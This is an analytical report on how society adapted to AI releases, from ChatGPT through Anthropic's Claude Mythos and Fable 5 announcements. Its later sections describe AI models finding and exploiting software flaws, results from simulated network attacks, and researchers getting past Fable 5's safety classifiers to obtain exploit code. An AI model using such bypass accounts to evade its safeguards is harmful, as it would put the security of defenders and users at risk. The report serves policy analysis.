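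Experts' forecasts were still far too slow on at least one milestone. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. By 2025 the median expert in a different survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

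Amateur and professional forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds even more than researchers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that their median date for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. ChatGPT came out ten months after January 2022, so some of the change may predate it.

### The present and the future

Public releases seem to have taught people roughly what AI can do now, but not how quickly it is improving. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked American adults and Anthropic's staff in August 2026 when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an ordinary email to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030,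 compared with 39% of the public.

More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

The difference between Anthropic's staff and the public seems to come from what they have seen AI do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of the public. Sacher and colleagues don't think the two groups have different theories of the economy. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, by about the same amount.

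The comparison has some weaknesses. The public survey drew 10,980 adults from a panel that people join online, so it left out anyone who doesn't use the internet, according to 박정환's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Those adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. The 1,334 Anthropic employees couldn't choose "don't know". People who expect little from AI are unlikely to work at Anthropic, and its employees have a financial stake in its success.

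The public isn't complacent, though. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth they implied for 2030. It was 5.4% a year for the median American adult, about twice the usual US rate, and 17.1% for the median employee. In a repeat of the public survey in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up five points from a month earlier.

The same pattern appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. All three groups expected AI to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. But superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028,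 experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

This fits Sutskever's view that people believe what they have seen. A launch shows people what AI can do at that point, but to learn how fast it is improving, they have to compare several launches. That is part of the job at Anthropic, but not for most teachers or shop managers. Anthropic's staff had also worked with models that the public had not seen. More frequent releases might narrow the gap a little, but published measurements of progress might do more.

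### Governments in 2023

Politicians reacted faster than the history of technology regulation would suggest, but ChatGPT did not prompt all of their work on AI. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Britain had outlined a light approach to AI regulation in July 2022, and the White House had issued a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" that October. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI risk framework in January 2023, but it was already writing the framework before ChatGPT's release because Congress had asked for one in a law passed two years before ChatGPT.

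In 2023, governments paid more attention to the most capable AI models and to the risk of catastrophe. On 16 May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider a new agency to license powerful AI. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, set up a bipartisan group to work on legislation, and in July seven companies accepted voluntary safety guidelines from the White House, as Fox News reported.

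President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about the largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test powerful models.

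These events are hard to attribute directly to ChatGPT, because GPT-4 came out in between. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 asked developers to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which had been public for eight days. It attracted more than 50,000 signatures within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a pause when they signed, and many wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public.

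Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who signed the letter, thought it also made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. He believed they had slowed down but admitted that nobody could know. Struckman and Kupiec concede that their sample was very small and included only signatories. But their interviews show how a launch can prompt adaptation even among people who don't use the product, because experts saw what the companies were selling and decided to warn everyone else.

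As with investment, ChatGPT brought the hearings and the summit forward by at most 15 weeks if GPT-4 would have alarmed officials just as much on its own. The benefit might be larger if hardly anyone outside the industry would have noticed GPT-4 without ChatGPT.

The table compares some of the responses with the pace of OpenAI's releases.

| Response | Date | Time after ChatGPT's launch | OpenAI's newest major model by then |
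|---|---|---|---|
| New York City blocks ChatGPT in schools | January 2023 | 1 month | GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT |
| Altman testifies in the Senate | May 2023 | 5½ months | GPT-4 |
| US executive order and Bletchley summit | October–November 2023 | 11 months | GPT-4 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 months | o3, five days before GPT-5 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 months | GPT-5.2 |

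Officials held hearings and signed declarations about as quickly as OpenAI released new generations of models, but binding rules took much longer. Between ChatGPT's launch and when the EU's duties took effect, OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 almost to GPT-5, and a new kind of model that reasons at length became standard.

The EU's delay came despite an early start. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for models that can do many different tasks, but member states had begun to add some before ChatGPT. Their agreed text came out six days after the launch, too soon for ChatGPT to have shaped it. In 2023, when chatbots were getting wide public attention, negotiators added extra duties for the most powerful models, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore probably changed the law's content, but the EU was going to pass the law anyway.

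### What was left in December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order's reporting duty applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Probably no model on the market had passed that threshold yet, so the duty ended at about the time it would have begun to have an effect.

The British and American safety institutes survived, and in 2024 they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which few people would have predicted two years earlier. However, they depend on the companies' cooperation, and both have shifted their emphasis. Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

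The EU AI Act's duties are in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. In the United States, the binding rules for developers of the most powerful models are state laws, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The White House accord of September 2026 covers only the six companies that signed it.

Congress has worked on many AI bills but has not passed anything comparable. Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the eleven would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents.

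A draft bill from June would have gone further, with twice-yearly audits of the leading companies. In exchange, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Democrat Lori Trahan had helped to write it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to outlast the November elections but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

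Nearly all of these rules apply to developers. The rules act on the early stages of the chain of harm that Bernardi and colleagues describe, where someone builds a capability and it spreads. They do little to help a hospital survive a cyberattack or a school notice that a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay. Officials have done some work of that kind, most visibly in 2026 after Claude Mythos and the discovery of weaknesses in cryptography, but they didn't learn of either from a public release.

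### Schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks about five weeks after its launch, mainly because it feared cheating and wrong answers. Pupils could still use it at home or on their phones. In May 2023 the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban and said the city's "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential.

In September 2026 New York City changed course again and banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students the same month, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These are the two largest school districts in the country.

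ChatGPT clearly caused the first ban, since nothing else could have. It is much harder to say whether any of the three decisions helped pupils, because the districts had so little evidence. Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

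Schools therefore changed their rules within weeks, years before researchers found out which rules worked. Many of the models in those studies must have been out of date when the review appeared in November 2026. The results give some support to rules based on how pupils use AI, such as letting it set exercises but not write essays. A ban by age is easier to enforce and may be sensible if teachers can't tell the two uses apart.

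Schools seem to have learned something in four years, since the 2026 bans followed long experience with pupils, while the first came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But a district that bans a tool, welcomes it and bans it again hasn't clearly adapted, because it has reacted to the technology twice without much evidence either time.

### Work

Businesses took around three years to learn to predict how much they would use AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares companies' predictions in a US Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026 with what they later did. At first they adopted AI more slowly than expected, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the expected rate. Better predictions make it easier to plan hiring and training, so this is a modest form of adaptation. The companies could hardly have learned this from announcements, because they had to see what happened when their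 own staff used the tools.

Anthropic's workforce may show what comes next. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior jobs make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August 2026, AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so they have begun to build tools to keep track of the agents. When managers hire, they put more weight on judgment and independence and less on technical knowledge.

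The tracking tools and new hiring criteria are examples of adaptation, while the shrinking share of junior jobs is disruption, at least for the people who would have got those jobs. It might also lead to a shortage of senior engineers later, since they usually start as junior ones. Wilmers and colleagues present the company as a possible leading indicator for the economy, but few employers have both access to the newest models before everyone else and a staff that knows how they work.

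Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American colleges fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%. Enrolment had grown quickly until this decline began, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Students were therefore probably reacting more to news about the job market, or to AI that could write whole programs, than to the original ChatGPT.

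Other causes may have contributed, especially for graduate programmes, which depend heavily on foreign students and therefore on visas. It is also unclear whether the fall is good. Students have avoided a bad investment if AI replaces most beginner programmers, but they have worsened a shortage if the world needs more people who understand AI systems well enough to check them. A student starting a four-year degree has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end of it, and the public and Anthropic's staff disagree about that.

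Many people are aware of what the technology is doing to them. In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 51% of people who use language models said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the models. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that losing the ability to think for oneself was their second most common fear, at 56%, behind job loss at 64%. This awareness is a first step toward adapting, but weekly use kept rising.

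### Alarm that fed the race

Some of the responses to ChatGPT made the race worse. A government that realises how powerful AI is can decide to make it safer, to get it first, or both. Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed one of his own on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February 2025 his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit, a successor to the one at Bletchley, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

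ChatGPT was at most a distant cause of the 2025 policies. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips before ChatGPT launched, and DeepSeek's R1 and a change of president came much closer to the policies. ChatGPT's role in the 2023 executive order is also uncertain, because the order came eleven months after the launch and another major model was released in between. If ChatGPT gets credit for the order, it should also get some of the blame for what replaced it.

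The boom also created companies with a reason to fight regulation. Mistral, a French AI developer, was founded in April 2023, and by November it was lobbying against strict rules for models like its own. France, Germany and Italy adopted much of its position and nearly removed the binding duties for such models from the AI Act. Habryka had worried that more competitors would make regulation harder to pass, and this is probably the clearest example.

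Investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a US political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. Companies that ask for regulation also try to shape it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal in Congress and weaker in others. Anthropic's bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

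OpenAI was already lobbying before it released ChatGPT, however. Perrigo reported in TIME in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Hardly any voters had heard of OpenAI then. If it had kept its chatbot private, it would still have had an interest in weak rules, and legislators would have faced much less public pressure to write strong ones.

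## Announcing capabilities without a public release

ChatGPT's release alarmed both officials and OpenAI's rivals. Announcing a model's capabilities without releasing it might warn officials while giving rivals much less to react to. OpenAI tested an early form of this approach with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic tried it in 2026 with a model that could do far more damage.

### GPT-2's staged release

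In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It held back the full version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, until November, and released intermediate sizes in May and August. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write that the stages gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. For example, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Because the full version scored only slightly higher than the August version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse by then.

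Other researchers could build their own versions of GPT-2 without waiting for the staged release, because the paper described the model well enough. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type about five times as large. The full GPT-2 stayed private for nine months partly because other people cooperated. Two research teams adopted staged releases. According to CSET, Connor Leahy, who later co-founded Conjecture, said he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

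OpenAI delayed public access to the full GPT-2 model in 2019, but it could not keep other developers from catching up. It had little reason to try, since it wanted researchers to discuss how to publish risky work and hardly anyone was selling language models then. By 2026, developers rarely published their methods and had far more money at stake.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line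 of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic described these two only after the maintainers had fixed them.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Some news reports put the total at about 40. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release the model to the public, though it hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

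Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. "It's very clear to us that we need to talk publicly about this," he said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. His estimate was in effect a forecast of Toner's adaptation buffer, the time defenders would have before the capability spread. Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it is unclear how much revenue the company gave up.

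### Who acted on the warning

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury on the day of the announcement. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

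American officials might have acted without a public announcement, because Anthropic was already discussing the model with parts of the government. Most foreign officials had no such access. The European Central Bank began to question banks about their defences, and the governor of the Bank of England said publicly that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report republished by the Miami Herald, describes both reactions. A confidential briefing in Washington would not have reached these officials, at least not so quickly.

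The best outside check came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but couldn't say whether the model could attack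 well-defended ones.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models. The first American executive order on AI after ChatGPT's release took 11 months. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the Mythos announcement, because by 2026 officials had a testing centre and three years of arguments about AI to build on. But it suggests that a public warning can prompt a government to act at least as fast as a popular product can.

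### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser that April with the help of an early version of Mythos. It had fixed 22 with the help of Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. This helped society adapt because it removed flaws before attackers had a comparable model. But it came from Mozilla's access to Mythos, and would have happened even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

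Many other projects found it much harder to keep up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that the security project Openwall (2026) reproduced on its mailing list. In the autumn VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The number of fixes had more than doubled, but the share of reported flaws that had been fixed had fallen from about 6% to 4%.

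These percentages make the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without review by an outside security firm, and warns that they may include false positives. The ledger also omits many repairs. It lists 217 fixes, fewer than the 271 made in Firefox alone, and the large partners mostly repair their own products. Anthropic reported in May that a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

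Even so, users remain just as exposed to a flaw Anthropic has found until someone fixes it. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Anthropic has its own bottleneck, because people have to review what the model finds. Earlier, when the ledger listed 23,019 possible flaws, VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through them at its pace then. VulnCheck expected other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and feared that attackers would too.

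### What rivals were already building

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer security tasks, and expanded its access programme for vetted defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic may have affected the date of OpenAI's announcement and the size of the programme, but it did not give OpenAI the idea. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the programme to February and the company's grants for defenders to 2023, and Axios reported on the day of the Mythos announcement that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies.

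On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the AI Security Institute said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, against three for Mythos. The difference is too small to mean much. Graham's estimate of at least six months was wrong, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested such a model in 23 days, so the announcement did not cause OpenAI to build it.

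The institute had seen rapid progress before Mythos. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The danger Anthropic announced would therefore probably have become public within weeks anyway, and OpenAI almost had the same capability already.

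China may have reacted more strongly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The New York Times that Mythos was "the second wake-up call after ChatGPT". Chinese banks and energy companies ran software with flaws that Mythos could find, but had no access to the model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* expects this to push Chinese developers harder to keep pace, including by training their models on the outputs of American ones. It also argues that this gives China more reason to negotiate with the United States about AI security.

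Nobody has shown that Chinese developers sped up because of Mythos. They were already trying to match American models, and a shortage of advanced chips limits how much faster they can go. But Anthropic's announcement did little to reassure them. Along with the warning, Anthropic made a case for racing, arguing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

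The table sets the main reactions side by side.

| Reaction | Effect | Already under way before 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| American bank chiefs meet Bessent and Powell | Adaptation | Anthropic was briefing parts of the government |
| European and other officials question banks and seek information | Adaptation | Little that officials have made public |
| Mozilla fixes 271 flaws | Adaptation | Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 since February |
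| President Trump orders voluntary vetting of new models | Adaptation | A government centre already tested some models |
| OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | Both | An access programme and a nearly finished model |
| GPT-5.5 comes close to Mythos | Race | Almost certainly all of the main training |
| Chinese developers have more reason to hurry | Race | A long effort to match American models |

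The evidence that the Mythos announcement helped society adapt is stronger than it was for ChatGPT's first weeks. The evidence that it sped up the race is weaker, partly because the race was already fast. A similar announcement in 2022 might have startled Google much more.

### Why a head start can beat both release and embargo

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to work out how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. The model helps both defenders and attackers. A laboratory gives it to defenders at once and to attackers after W weeks, so a W of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

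Defenders have more work to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it, which takes nine weeks at the rate the researchers assume. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write working code that exploits it. They can also identify a flaw by analyzing the patch after it ships.

Each step has a fixed chance of success per week. If the chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos, attackers have a 0.31 chance of finding the flaw and a 0.26 chance of turning it into an exploit, so they need

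1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks.

Defenders with Mythos have the same chance of finding the flaw, a 0.31 chance of writing the patch and a 0.37 chance of testing it successfully. Shipping takes one more week:

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

The table repeats this rough calculation with the paper's rates for Opus 4.6, the previous generation. It leaves out attacks that start from a shipped patch.

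| Policy | Defenders ship a patch | Attackers have an exploit | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo: both use Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |
| Public release: both use Mythos | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
| Head start: only defenders use Mythos | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |

A public release speeds up both attackers and defenders but widens the attackers' lead. An embargo also leaves attackers ahead, because defenders have only the older model. Defenders can ship a patch first only if they get the new model before attackers do, and users still need time to install the patch.

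In the full game, with two flaws, the laboratory does best with a window of 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than under a public release. The researchers then took a simpler version with one flaw and varied the success rates at random within their margins of uncertainty. Some head start was best in 95% of the trials for Mythos, and in at least 80% for each of three earlier generations. The typical window for Mythos in this version was only 12 weeks.

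The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for any particular length. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates by reading benchmark results in the roles of five different security experts. The researchers also chose the penalty for each week of delay, from a range in which neither releasing immediately nor waiting forever would obviously be best. They present the result as a strategy and do not claim to have found a precise duration.

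The paper's patching rates look too optimistic for open-source software. They imply that defenders with Mythos ship a patch about seven weeks after finding a flaw, but of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, the ledger lists at most 217 as fixed by the autumn. The game has at most three flaws at a time, while real maintainers received thousands of reports. Landolt and colleagues find that defenders' success depends most on writing and testing patches, so help for maintainers might matter more than a longer window.

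The game also has only one laboratory, so attackers keep the older model until that laboratory gives them the new one. The researchers leave competition between laboratories to future work. In reality, OpenAI had a similar model within weeks. Defenders kept much of their head start because OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5, so that head start depended on OpenAI's restraint as well as Anthropic's. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag by eight months, which would leave room for a 24-week window but not a much longer one.

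The game also doesn't show whether a laboratory should announce anything, since the laboratory could give defenders the model in private. A public warning could still help if it persuades people to install patches sooner. In the game, attackers stop using shipped patches as a guide once users install them within a little over two weeks instead of nine.

### Fable 5 and the government's order

After a nine-week wait, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful security work. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still receive nothing dangerous.

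Three days later the US government banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, the order did almost nothing to keep the capability from attackers.

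Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more ordinary programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. While it was unavailable, companies whose automated work had stopped moved to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The controls were meant to keep a capability from foreigners, but they also sent some business to China, probably for only a few weeks.

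The April warning probably contributed to the order. Officials had spent two months hearing how dangerous this class of model was, so a report of a bypass would have sounded far worse to them than the same report about an ordinary chatbot. There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview.

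The episode makes it harder to treat announcing a capability and releasing it as alternatives. Anthropic's warning gave defenders nine weeks before the release, but it also served as an introduction to the product. Rivals learned of the capability in April, and in June they got a model to study and evidence of how many customers depended on it.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a later warning without releasing a product. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had told the US government first. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do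 not affect the newer American standards, which experts designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

Defenders can act on this warning without knowing the details, because replacement encryption already exists. After the Mythos announcement, each flaw needed its own patch, but here a single instruction to switch to the replacement covers most of the work. Carrying it out across old equipment could still take years. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the switch.

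Rivals learn from the statement that AI can find such weaknesses, which may be the most valuable single fact for anyone deciding whether to look for them. They don't get a model or evidence of demand. A hostile government now has a reason to use its best models to search every commonly used algorithm for weaknesses. It would probably have found some eventually, since two companies did so independently. If a third discovery was coming soon anyway, the companies gave little away and defenders gained time, but if it was years off, the announcement may have made it happen sooner.

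Investors also reacted to findings they could not assess. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance (Bloomingbit, 2026, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*). Naming the algorithms would have prevented some of the confusion, but it would also have given attackers a starting point.

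### Who gets the head start

All 11 of Anthropic's named launch partners for Mythos were American, and Britain was the only other country to get access in the first weeks. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on terms. Germany's cybersecurity agency met Anthropic's staff but did not get to use the model. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told The New York Times that a company could now restrict access using criteria that are "opaque and unappealable".

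In the United States, schools, hospitals and small utilities have few security staff and often run old software that no longer receives patches. A Just Security article predicts that many such organisations will move to services run by the few large companies that Anthropic chose for early access. This might protect the organisations quite well, but it would also give those companies more business and control over more of the world's computing.

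OpenAI criticised this approach in its April announcement, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers to verify people's identities and admit anyone who meets published criteria. This is fairer to a small hospital's security consultant, but each additional user makes a leak more likely. Even with Anthropic's much smaller group, unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos within weeks through one of the company's vendors. In October Anthropic moved some way towards OpenAI's approach by opening three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

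Governments also influence which organisations get access. The White House reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more. A government may have good security reasons to keep the list short, but foreign governments will reasonably suspect that it also wants to keep an advantage. A country that is warned of a danger but can't get the tool to defend against it has a strong reason to build its own or buy one from a rival.

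### Checking the danger

Anthropic earns money and attention when people believe its models are extraordinarily powerful. Some people suspected hype, as they had with GPT-2. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether the model marked a new era of hacking or was a fairly normal step that Anthropic had exaggerated.

Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's claims in the first weeks. VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing. Researchers normally protect users by keeping a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, so a low count was to be expected, and an exaggerated claim would be hard to expose.

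Anthropic partly dealt with this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text, for many reports. When it later publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report existed when the hash was published. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94%. VulnCheck doubted an earlier figure of 91.4%, because the ledger then contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also cited Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Only one of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl turned out to be a real vulnerability.

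The results from curl and Firefox are compatible, since Firefox is a far larger program and Mozilla could work closely with Anthropic. Together with the British tests, they suggest that Mythos was a real advance and that some of its reports wasted maintainers' time. After a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery described in the cryptography statement is new and valid. That is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger, though the public still has to trust an agency that cannot show how it reached its conclusion.

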